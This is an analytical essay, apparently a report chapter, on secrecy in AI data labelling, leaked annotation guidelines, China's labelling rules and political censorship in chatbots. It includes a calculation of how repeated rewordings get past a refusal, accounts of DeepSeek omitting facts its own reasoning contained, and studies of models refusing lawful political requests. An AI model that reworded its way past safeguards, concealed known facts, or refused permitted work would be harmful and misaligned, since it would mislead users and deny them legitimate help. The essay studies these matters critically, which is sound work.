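A company can hide some facts about a labelling project without hiding others. Ali, who coordinated the car-damage project in Sofia, had the client's instructions and software but didn't know what the labels were for. When someone grades chatbot answers for a project with a code name, the purpose is fairly obvious, but the company's identity isn't.

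### Annotators who don't know the client

*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a year spent mapping labelling platforms such as Appen and Telus. Their job posts commonly gave a project nickname and a short description but didn't name the final client, and people who accepted a task often had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. One project paid people for 10 photographs and 10 short videos of identity documents, such as passports and gun licences. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9 and Indians $7, without learning where the documents would end up. Appen didn't answer questions about the projects' clients, purpose or privacy.

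Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret* summarises a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that workers on Scale AI's platform Remotasks often had to keep their tasks secret without understanding them. But some annotators know the client. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, employees of the outsourcing firm Sama used Meta's own software when they worked on Meta's AI products.

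Workers who know who the client is can try to hold it responsible. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes a lawsuit against Meta by 43 content moderators whom Sama had hired in Kenya. The moderators alleged that they had lost their jobs and been blacklisted for trying to form a union. Workers who knew their project only by a nickname could hardly have brought such a case. Knowing the client doesn't settle who is liable, however. Meta and Google have both argued in court that their contractors are responsible.

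NDAs also silence people who know whom they worked for. A data worker told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but her NDA prevented her from naming it. One of Appen's terms-of-use pages tells workers not to discuss confidential information in outside "groups or chats".

Dias found her sources by joining such groups. There she learned that Brazilians were checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, on subjects such as politics and floods. They had to judge 40 posts an hour to earn $3.50, and under pressure some asked ChatGPT to classify the posts. If the workers kept quiet, neither Meta nor the public could easily discover that some of the supposedly human judgments came from a chatbot. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions about the work.

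### Developers that won't name their suppliers

An outsider could also start with a developer and try to find out which firms label its data. Silva, writing for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, says that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they used. The article's title is *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, where "terms and conditions" mainly means working conditions, not NDA clauses.

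Silva's claim about refusals probably draws on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Three of the questions cover the five largest sources of data that people produce for training, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Amazon, Google and Meta all submitted reports to the index, so if Silva relied on it, "refused" may mean that they left these answers out.

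The three questions belong to a group of 12 on how a developer acquires data. A separate group of four covers the developer's policy on how its model should behave, including its default system prompt.

| Developer | Data acquisition | Model behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 75% |
| Meta | 33% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 100% |
| Amazon | 17% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 75% |
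| xAI | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

Most of these developers disclose much more about how they want their models to behave than about the data they train them on. Google's 33 per cent for data acquisition doesn't show what it disclosed about annotators, because the score also covers web crawling and licensed text. IBM's full score, however, shows that a developer can answer all three questions about annotators.

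Confidential contracts probably don't explain the low scores. On several questions, Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to developers that couldn't answer because of a contract, as long as they were clear about the restriction.

Silva used news reports, union statements and company publications to identify suppliers without the developers' help. Silva found at least 30 firms supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon had 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. Such a list is probably incomplete, and it can't show which firm labelled data for which model. When SOMO asked for comment, Scale AI wouldn't confirm that it worked for Amazon.

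Requesters also encourage secrecy through the suppliers they recommend. Amazon's cloud marketplace lists labelling firms, and according to Silva, Amazon says in its promotional materials that it checks the firms' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks working conditions.

### Labelling without knowing the purpose

Participants in GIZ's African consultation said that companies didn't tell workers what the data was for, how it would be used or what risks it carried. Annotators drew boxes and polygons around objects without learning the purpose of the dataset. Layers of subcontracting also made it hard to tell who was responsible for wages and complaints. GIZ consulted workers, organisers and researchers, most of them anonymous. Their accounts are good evidence that companies keep such information from some workers in Africa, but they don't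 show how often.

Purpose can affect which label is correct. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that the paracetamol message is an emergency. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from missing a real emergency. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if she marks it as an emergency and p × M if she doesn't. She should therefore mark it when

p > F / (F + M)

If the label only adds a helpline number to the answer, missing an emergency might be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so an annotator should mark the message if she thinks the chance of an emergency is above 10 per cent. If the label locks the user's account, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. An annotator who puts the chance at 30 per cent should therefore mark the message in the first case but not in the second. A guideline can set the threshold for her, but if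 it doesn't cover the message, she has to guess what the label will do.

### Human work behind automated products

Companies usually present AI models as fully automated, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. The paper cites Amazon Go, a chain of shops without tills, where hundreds of workers in India reportedly helped the checkout run smoothly.

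*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job as the person behind AI sex bots. He exchanged sexual messages under different personas with people he suspected were in the United States. If they thought they were writing to software, they couldn't make an informed choice about what to tell him. Writing live replies goes further than labelling, but ordinary labelling can also expose users' conversations. The screenwriter quoted earlier began by grading a real user's chat.

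Human labelling for mainstream chatbots is less secret. OpenAI described its contractors in the InstructGPT paper, and Wan and colleagues report that several developers said in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. Users can sometimes find out whether a chatbot relied on human labelling, but only by looking outside the conversation.

### What the leaked guidelines contained

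Leaks have made a few labelling guidelines public. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the labelling firm Surge AI left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" in a public Google Doc. Surge had last updated it in July 2024. The firm hires annotators through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech, and its clients include Google and OpenAI.

Surge's introduction told annotators that most of the changes "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It also said that if they personally thought something was fine but marked it as unsafe, they might be misreading the rules or "overthinking it". Surge was thus asking annotators to trust their own judgment when it was more permissive than their reading of the rules.

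The exception was medical advice, which Surge never allowed. A chatbot had to "serve a punt disclaimer" saying that it couldn't give medical advice and that the user should consult a professional. If annotators applied this rule literally, they would have to reject an accurate answer to a parent who asked how much paracetamol is too much, and the parent would get a disclaimer instead of the maximum dose. Surge may have distinguished general information from advice, but the extracts in Inc. don't show whether it did.

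Other rules depended on wording. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" It shouldn't explain how to make a 3D-printed gun, but could describe how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push a "gay agenda", but could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. As Futurism pointed out, the ban on encouraging illegal acts is vague because laws vary between countries.

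Surge also told annotators to mark claims that AI would take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour, told Inc. that this reflected a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. That may be reading too much into the rule, which excludes a topic from a list of dangerous content. Someone could write such a rule and still think AI takeover is a serious risk.

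Surge replied that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative. The first version may have been that old, but Surge had updated the text a year before Inc.'s article. It is also odd for a research document to advise annotators on how to avoid marking too much as unsafe. Inc. didn't identify a client that used the guideline, though, so outsiders can't tell which chatbot, if any, was trained on labels that followed it. Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company.

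Later that month Business Insider reported on a Surge spreadsheet of websites that annotators should use or avoid when improving Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* notes that the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider raised the matter. The extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used* lists Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine among the permitted sources, and The New York Times and Reddit among the barred ones. Such a list can affect what a model learns, even without any rule about opinions, because it determines where annotators look for facts.

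Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement" and that it had learned of the document only that day. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic's account is right, a labelling firm had written part of a guideline without the requester's knowledge. A public guideline would have let outsiders check Anthropic and also let Anthropic check its supplier.

The largest leak came from Scale AI. In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed 85 of Scale's Google Docs, totalling thousands of pages. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included instructions, training data and other project material for Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with a link could open them, although Scale had marked some as confidential. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Inc. reported that Scale began restricting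 access after Business Insider's story.

### Testing the case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. The table gives a judgment on how far four common reasons justify each kind of secrecy.

| Reason | Hiding the client from annotators | Hiding the purpose from annotators | Hiding the guideline from the public | Hiding human labelling from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
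| Trade secrets | Weakly | Technical details only | Partly | No |
| Unreleased products | Until release | Until release | Until release | No |
| Users gaming the rules | No | No | Some safety rules | No |
| Personal data | No | No | Only real examples | No |

Developers have a real case for keeping parts of a detailed labelling guideline private, because it can show a rival which weaknesses they are trying to fix. Silva recounts that Google reportedly left Scale to keep its strategy and data from Meta. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from a US advocacy group, warns that foreign investors in American labelling firms could give competitors access to valuable data and intellectual property.

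The case for hiding the client from annotators is weaker, because annotators already read the manual. Code names offer some protection, since a rival's employee could sign up as an annotator, and a manual is less useful to a rival who doesn't know whose it is. But an NDA could cover the client's name as well as the manual, and annotators would still know whom they were working for.

IBM's full score suggests that disclosure needn't ruin a developer. But IBM sells to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary users to ask where training data came from. IBM also said that one of its models cost only $10 million in total. A developer that spends far more might lose more by showing competitors its training methods.

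A company may want to keep its labelling guideline secret because it could reveal an unreleased product to competitors. This reason no longer applies once the product goes on sale. Even before then, the company can tell annotators that they are grading medical answers for a consumer chatbot without describing its new features.

A requester may also have a scientific reason to hide its purpose for a while, because annotators who know what it hopes to find may supply it. The petrol station team in Buenos Aires tried to guess what its client would value. Researchers often withhold a hypothesis from participants for this reason, but they can explain it afterwards, and a labelling firm could do the same. A firm that hides the purpose because annotators would refuse the work, as some might with surveillance, is not doing so to get better data.

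**Users gaming the rules.** Someone who read Surge's guideline would learn to ask how "people" break into offices instead of how "I" can. A persistent user could discover this by trial and error, however. Suppose each rewording has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past a refusal. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.95^n

After 45 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90 per cent. Secrecy therefore slows down a user who keeps trying and gives the developer a series of refusals to notice. This has some value when the answer could help someone build a weapon. It has much less value for a rule on which newspapers annotators may consult, because knowing that rule gives a user nothing dangerous.

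Developers can also publish most of their rules and withhold a few. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, says that the public version may omit some details but is consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. Such a document doesn't reveal the instructions annotators read, so outsiders can't check whether those instructions match it.

Labelling tasks can contain real users' conversations, and project files can identify annotators. A company should protect this personal data, but it can remove it before publishing a guideline. Otherwise, concern for personal data is a reason for more openness, because users need to know that a person may read their messages, and someone asked to photograph a passport needs to know which company will receive it.

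## Labelling used for political censorship

A company that keeps its labelling guideline secret may only be protecting a product. But if the company wrote the guideline to carry out a government's political rules, secrecy also stops users from finding out which answers the government has forbidden.

Labels can serve political censorship in two ways. Annotators can sort other people's posts by subject or sensitivity to train a classifier that finds similar posts for a censor to read or delete. They can also write and rank a chatbot's answers so that it learns to refuse certain questions or word its answers differently, in which case the censor may have nothing to delete.

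### A leaked dataset for sorting the news

Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found an example of the first kind on an unsecured server in China linked to the search company Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the dataset's size at 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed a small part of it. Each item contains an article, usually from 2024, and the same instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories.

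Most of the known categories are ordinary subjects such as culture and sport. The dataset's makers gave the highest priority to three categories: military matters, "social developments" and "current affairs developments". Social developments include emergencies and disputes over livelihoods. The only specific example in the 38 descriptions is Taiwan's political situation, which is listed under current affairs.

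Nobody has established who owns the dataset. China Media Project couldn't confirm whether it was Baidu's, or whether a company or a regulator chose the categories. It is also unclear whether people or a model produced the labels. When the researchers pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, it returned a category in a machine-readable format, so a model could have done all the labelling. That would not be unusual in China, where the state broadcaster CCTV says machines do about 60 per cent of data labelling. People may still have checked the results, and someone may have used them to train a smaller classifier.

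The categories show which subjects somebody wanted to watch, but not which articles they wanted to remove. Military news includes both a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which was part of an official publicity campaign, and a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a powder keg. Stories about officials jailed for corruption appeared under two priority categories. The instruction gives the purpose as "public opinion monitoring", an established Chinese industry that reports on online discussion to officials and companies. In 2013 local governments made up 57 per cent of its clients. The dataset is therefore better evidence of surveillance than of deletion, although censors also need to find posts before they can delete them.

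A censor would want such labels because they can help reduce the number of posts that people have to read. Suppose one post in a thousand describes a protest, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those posts but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Out of a million posts, it would flag 950 correctly and about 20,000 wrongly. Deleting every flagged post would remove about 21 unrelated posts for each one about a protest, but if people checked the flagged posts first, they would have to read about 21,000 posts instead of a million.

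### China's rules for labelling chatbot data

China has published rules for the second kind of labelling, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise the main duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. Article 21 sets penalties under existing laws.

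Article 8 requires developers to write clear and workable annotation rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy, and train annotators to know and obey the law. The details are in SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), the final version of the draft standard that contained the Beijing example. It took effect in November 2025, and the news service MLex hosts the full Chinese text. SAMR classes it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't automatically bind companies, but requesters and outside assessors can use it when they inspect labelled data. The drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and police research bodies.

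Suppose an annotator receives the question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" Liu won the Nobel peace prize while China held him in prison for advocating political reform. Before labelling anything, the annotator must pass an exam that covers the law as well as the labelling rules. The item then goes through up to four people:

1. The annotator writes an answer or ranks several, using a guideline for safety data that is separate from the one for ordinary tasks.
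2. A reviewer, who must be someone else, approves or rejects the result.
3. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes a final ruling and can accept the label, discard the item or send it back.
4. A supervisor spot-checks everyone's work.

The safety guideline must include sample answers that avoid the risk and steer the user in a positive direction, so an annotator may write, for example, a reply about a more acceptable subject instead of a refusal. Companies write the guideline, settle disputes through an arbitrator and record the rulings. The government decides which kinds of content are forbidden, so officials can influence the labels without reading them.

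SAMR changed several numbers and rules between the 2024 draft and the final version.

| Rule | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safety items | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of all labels, recommended |
| Items for each risk | No minimum | At least 200, recommended |
| When a safety batch is void | More than 5% of safety items fail | Unchanged |
| Separate people | One role per person in each task | Annotator and reviewer must differ |

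The new minimum of 200 items partly offsets the cut from 30 to 3 per cent. The draft listed 31 risks. If the final list is equally long and each risk needs its own 200 items, a developer needs 6,200 safety items. That would be about 12 per cent of a dataset of 50,000 labels, four times the recommended minimum share. The 3 per cent rule would require more items only in datasets of more than about 207,000 labels.

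The 5 per cent rule puts pressure on labelling firms. If a firm's annotators get 4 per cent of safety items wrong at random, about 15 per cent of its 300-item batches will exceed the limit, and the firm must discard them. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would lose hardly any. The rule for non-safety data is harsher, because the whole batch is void if a manual check finds any illegal or harmful content. If one item in 500 is illegal or harmful, an inspector who reads 200 items has a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one.

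These penalties probably encourage caution, because a reviewer can easily spot a forbidden sentence about Liu but will find nothing forbidden in a bland refusal. SAMR requires safety answers to be "reasonable", which a reviewer could use to reject a needless refusal, but excessive caution is harder to prove than the presence of a forbidden sentence.

### What annotators must treat as a political risk

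SAMR put the list of risks in an appendix to the draft. The final version refers annotators to a companion standard instead. In the draft, the first of five headings is content that violates socialist core values. It covers:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or harming the state's image
- separatism, and undermining national unity or social stability
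- terrorism and extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence and pornography
- false and harmful information
- anything else that laws or regulations prohibit

Much of this wording comes from Article 4. The other four headings cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. Many developers elsewhere would also label incitement to terrorism or invasion of privacy as a risk. But an annotator using this list has to put criticism that harms the state's image in the same category as terrorism.

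Neither version of the standard contains a politically sensitive example. The final version replaces the question about the red light with questions about pirated software and perpetual motion machines, and its rejected answer about Beijing now tells the traveller to visit Nanjing instead. So outsiders can see which subjects are risky, but not what an annotator should write about Liu or about Tiananmen Square in 1989. How closely companies follow the rules is also uncertain. The Georgetown University centre that translated SAMR's companion standard doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese developers are competing so hard.

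### How often Chinese models refuse

Published rules don't show how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from labels. The model may know little about Liu because its pretraining text rarely mentioned him. A filter outside the model may also block the question before the model sees it, or remove the answer afterwards. Let i be the share of questions that an input filter blocks, m the share of the remaining questions that the model refuses, and o the share of the model's answers that an output filter removes. The share of questions that go unanswered is

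1 − (1 − i) × (1 − m) × (1 − o)

If 60 per cent of questions go unanswered, the model may have refused that whole 60 per cent, or filters may have blocked some of it. For example, the total would also be 60 per cent if the input filter blocked 20 per cent of questions, the model refused 20 per cent of the rest, and the output filter removed 37.5 per cent of the answers.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Chinese models also gave some strange answers, including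 one that described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't simply worse at answering questions or more cautious about everything. The timing is also consistent with regulation having an effect, because ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may explain the difference. They don't claim to have shown that the regulations caused the refusals.

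The refusal counts may also reflect causes other than censorship. Short answers containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" counted as refusals, so a model that had never learned about a dissident could appear to be censoring him.

### Slant from pretraining text

Pan and Xu repeated their questions in English to test whether Chinese text explained the refusals. Models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet, which may well contribute to the refusals without explaining most of them.

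Pretraining text can slant a model's answers even when nobody has labelled any. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text often used for training. They found more than 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the total, that shared long passages with articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would leave most of the material in place.

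The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the version trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country, while the one trained on ordinary web text still called it autocratic. All the versions received the same standard English fine-tuning after the extra pretraining, so labels can't explain the difference between them.

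This is the clearest causal evidence available on any part of the question, but it concerns tone, not refusals. Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, but they did find the expected pattern in commercial models. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and another language, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't have to follow China's annotation rules, so a chatbot can favour a government even if that government has no power over its labels.

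In other cases the model has clearly learned the facts it leaves out. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, describes a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's final answers with its reasoning, the text it writes before answering. The reasoning included sensitive facts that the model then changed or omitted in its answers. Missing pretraining text can't explain that, but fine-tuning or hidden instructions could.

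### Filters outside the model

DeepSeek users have seen answers censored as they appear on screen. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. It listed several scientists, but when it reached "Liu…" the entire text vanished, though the model itself would evidently have named him.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied such filters by intercepting the traffic between a user's browser and five Chinese chatbots. They sent 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, testing each five times. Services blocked material when the user sent a question, when the model searched the web, and when it produced an answer. They blocked questions very consistently, but answers much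 less so. In some cases the browser received a nearly complete answer that it never displayed.

A nearly complete answer on the user's computer shows that the model didn't refuse, so something outside it did the censoring. When a service blocks the question, the result is less informative because it doesn't show what the model would have written. The model behind the filter could also have been heavily censored in training.

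Ablove and colleagues think Chinese providers need filters outside the model because training a model to refuse is too unreliable to satisfy the law. China's internet regulator also seems to pay attention to these filters. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign, in which companies such as 360 improved their models for recognising and blocking politically sensitive content, and the developer of BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources. A company that sorts posts with a classifier can put a similar one in front of its chatbot, so the two kinds of labelling can end up in the same product.

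### What is left for labels to explain

Some of the censorship is probably built into the models themselves. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's official guidance from them. Global Voices cites a comparison of two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. The earlier version's answer described China's disputes in the South China Sea in detail, while the answer from an update a few months later was less detailed and defended China's position more firmly. If both versions started from the same pretrained model, the change must have come from later training or from instructions, but the comparison covers only one question.

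Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and varied only the setting, using China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. When they asked the Chinese model Kimi to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, it supplied a practical plan. When they changed the location to China, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

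| Models' origin | Refused when set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (4 models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (4 models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The 24 per cent is a rough measure of how cautious the Chinese models are about politics anywhere. The remaining 62 percentage points depend on the mention of China. American models have a smaller gap of the same kind, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause. The American models may have learned that political activity in China is dangerous for the people involved, or picked up the avoidance from text and labels.

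Refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people and 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54 and 24 per cent. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned with stopping people from organising than with silencing criticism. However, the models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than that research would predict.

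The breadth of these refusals doesn't seem to come from an inability to recognise mere criticism. Three of the four Chinese models classified all the requests, and they correctly recognised mere criticism as such 95 per cent of the time. One would expect such broad refusals if annotators had learned that an unnecessary refusal was safer than a forbidden answer. But Liu and colleagues say their results would also fit safety training whose effects spread to related subjects, or the influence of pretraining text.

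The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese. The models also deflected more often, giving heavily qualified replies or sending users to official channels in 23 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. These replies resemble the positive steering that SAMR wants from annotators, but a hidden instruction could also produce them. CEIAS mentions that researchers got Alibaba's Qwen3 to output rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive", but a model's description of its own rules may be invented.

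| Researchers | Cause they can isolate | Causes they can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | None directly; they make general weakness an unlikely main cause | Pretraining text, labels, hidden instructions, some filters |
| Waight and colleagues | Added pretraining text, for a model's tone | Causes of refusals, which they didn't measure |
| Liu and colleagues | The country named in a request | All stages of training, plus filters |
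| Ablove and colleagues | Filters that act after the model has answered | Reasons why the model itself refuses |

None of these researchers saw the labels that Chinese developers used. A Chinese developer could easily test the labels' effect directly by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model, with political safety items in only one copy's data, and asking both the same questions without filters. Outsiders would have to write their own labels from SAMR's list. Their results would show what effect such labels can have, but the companies' actual labels might have had a different effect.

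### Telling censorship from a safety refusal

A developer can describe almost any refusal as a safety measure, and SAMR uses one word for both safety and security. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. That is a good start, but governments also require companies to withhold instructions for making weapons. Three questions can help to separate the cases:

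1. Does a government, or someone else with power, require or reward the refusal?
2. Does the chatbot respond differently when only the country, party or leader in the request changes?
3. Would an answer put anyone in danger, as opposed to embarrassing or inconveniencing people in power?

A refusal is political censorship if the company is following a government's rules, its chatbot answers similar questions about other countries, and the answer wouldn't endanger anyone. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent fails the second and third conditions, because the chatbot refuses whichever country the user names and the answer could kill people. Refusing to say who Liu Xiaobo was meets all three if the company is following China's Interim Measures and its chatbot freely describes dissidents from other countries.

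The petition is a harder case because someone who organises one in China may run a real risk of arrest. A chatbot therefore has reason to be more careful than it would be about Canada, but it could warn the user and still help. A refusal protects the user no better than a clear warning would, and it also denies help to people who have already weighed the risk.

The second question can miss censorship that treats everyone alike. If a government banned chatbots from criticising any head of state, a chatbot would respond the same way whichever leader the user named. The third question still catches this ban, because criticising a leader endangers nobody, but the ban would pass the test as a whole unless one also compared the chatbot's responses about leaders with those about ordinary citizens.

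The test also identifies political bias that isn't state censorship. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models wrote one criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, and the Board found no sign that such a policy existed. The refusals treated leaders differently and protected nobody. There is no evidence that a government ordered them, although the result for people who want to criticise Xi is much the same as if one had.

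### The US order on ideological neutrality

The United States is a harder case, in which the government asks for neutrality. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it objects to ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias.

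The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which describe a model and how its developer tested it. They must also give users a way to report answers that seem to break the principles.

There is a reasonable case for the order. A government has to choose which software its staff use, and an official who asks a factual question shouldn't get an answer shaped by the developer's politics. The order still lets companies sell other models to the public. It also responds to a real failure. Waight and colleagues recall that Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing how they instruct and evaluate a model,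 which is more than most developers disclose about their labels.

The case against the order starts with its examples of dogma, which are all ideas associated with the left. They give vendors a good idea of which answers officials will complain about, and those officials work for a president who has taken a side. Keeping a separate model for the government is expensive, so a vendor may change its labels for all customers. Because "ideological" is vague, a cautious company may also avoid subjects that the order doesn't prohibit, as Chinese developers appear to do under China's rules.

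On the first question of the test, the US government rewards compliance through contracts, whereas China makes it a condition of offering a service to the public. The third question doesn't justify withholding accurate information about discrimination, because that information endangers nobody. The second question is decisive. The neutrality principle itself applies to every ideology, requires no refusals and lets users ask for a partisan argument, so the order as written isn't censorship. It would become censorship if agencies rejected models for accurate answers about racism against black applicants but accepted equally firm answers about DEI programmes that disadvantage white applicants.

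That would be hard to see in the documents agencies collect. A vendor could comply by adding one line to its labelling guideline, much as xAI told its tutors to look for "woke ideology", and a model card need not mention it. Testing the model's answers would be more revealing. An auditor could write pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, then count the pairs in which the model refuses or evades just one of the two. If b is the number of pairs in which it avoids only the left-leaning request, and c the number in which it avoids only the right-leaning one, then

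z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

should be close to zero for an even-handed model. With b = 30 and c = 12, z is about 2.8, a difference that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. If the auditor ran the same test on the version the vendor sold before the order and found no such gap, the vendor's changes would be the likely cause.

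## Labelling that sorts people into categories

Agencies that buy chatbots worry about what the chatbots say about groups of people, but other AI systems assign individuals to groups. A camera may classify a passer-by as angry, or a message filter may classify a sender as an extremist.

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, calls this profiling. It covers any form of automated processing that uses personal data to "evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as performance at work, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. A shop that counts its customers by age to get an overall picture isn't necessarily profiling them, according to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities.

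By this definition, an annotator who marks a stranger's photograph "angry" usually isn't profiling the stranger, because a human made the judgment and nobody will use it to evaluate that person. The label affects other people later:

1. Annotators label thousands of photographs.
2. Training adjusts a model until it gives each photograph a high score for the label that annotators chose.
3. A camera records someone no annotator has ever seen, and the model scores the image for every category.
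4. The system stores the top-scoring category or sends an alert, and someone may act on it.

Profiling begins when the model scores the new person. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where s_k is the score for category k out of n:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The model's probabilities always add up to one, so it assigns everyone to the categories on the requester's list. The Bulgarian client for whom annotators in Sofia labelled faces allowed seven ethnicities, none of them Arab or Middle Eastern. A model trained on those labels would have to divide the probability for a Syrian man among seven categories that don't fit him, and it might well give one of them 90 per cent. That figure would mean only that he resembles the photographs in that category more than those in the other six.

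Annotators can label people directly, for example by marking a face as Asian or sad. They can also label traits that later serve as proxies for people, such as a phrase, a make of car or a football shirt. Labelling platforms can also profile the annotators themselves, by recording how they work to decide whom to trust. A law against labelling faces by religion would not prevent an annotator from labelling a prayer, or protect that annotator from being profiled.

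### ImageNet's categories for people

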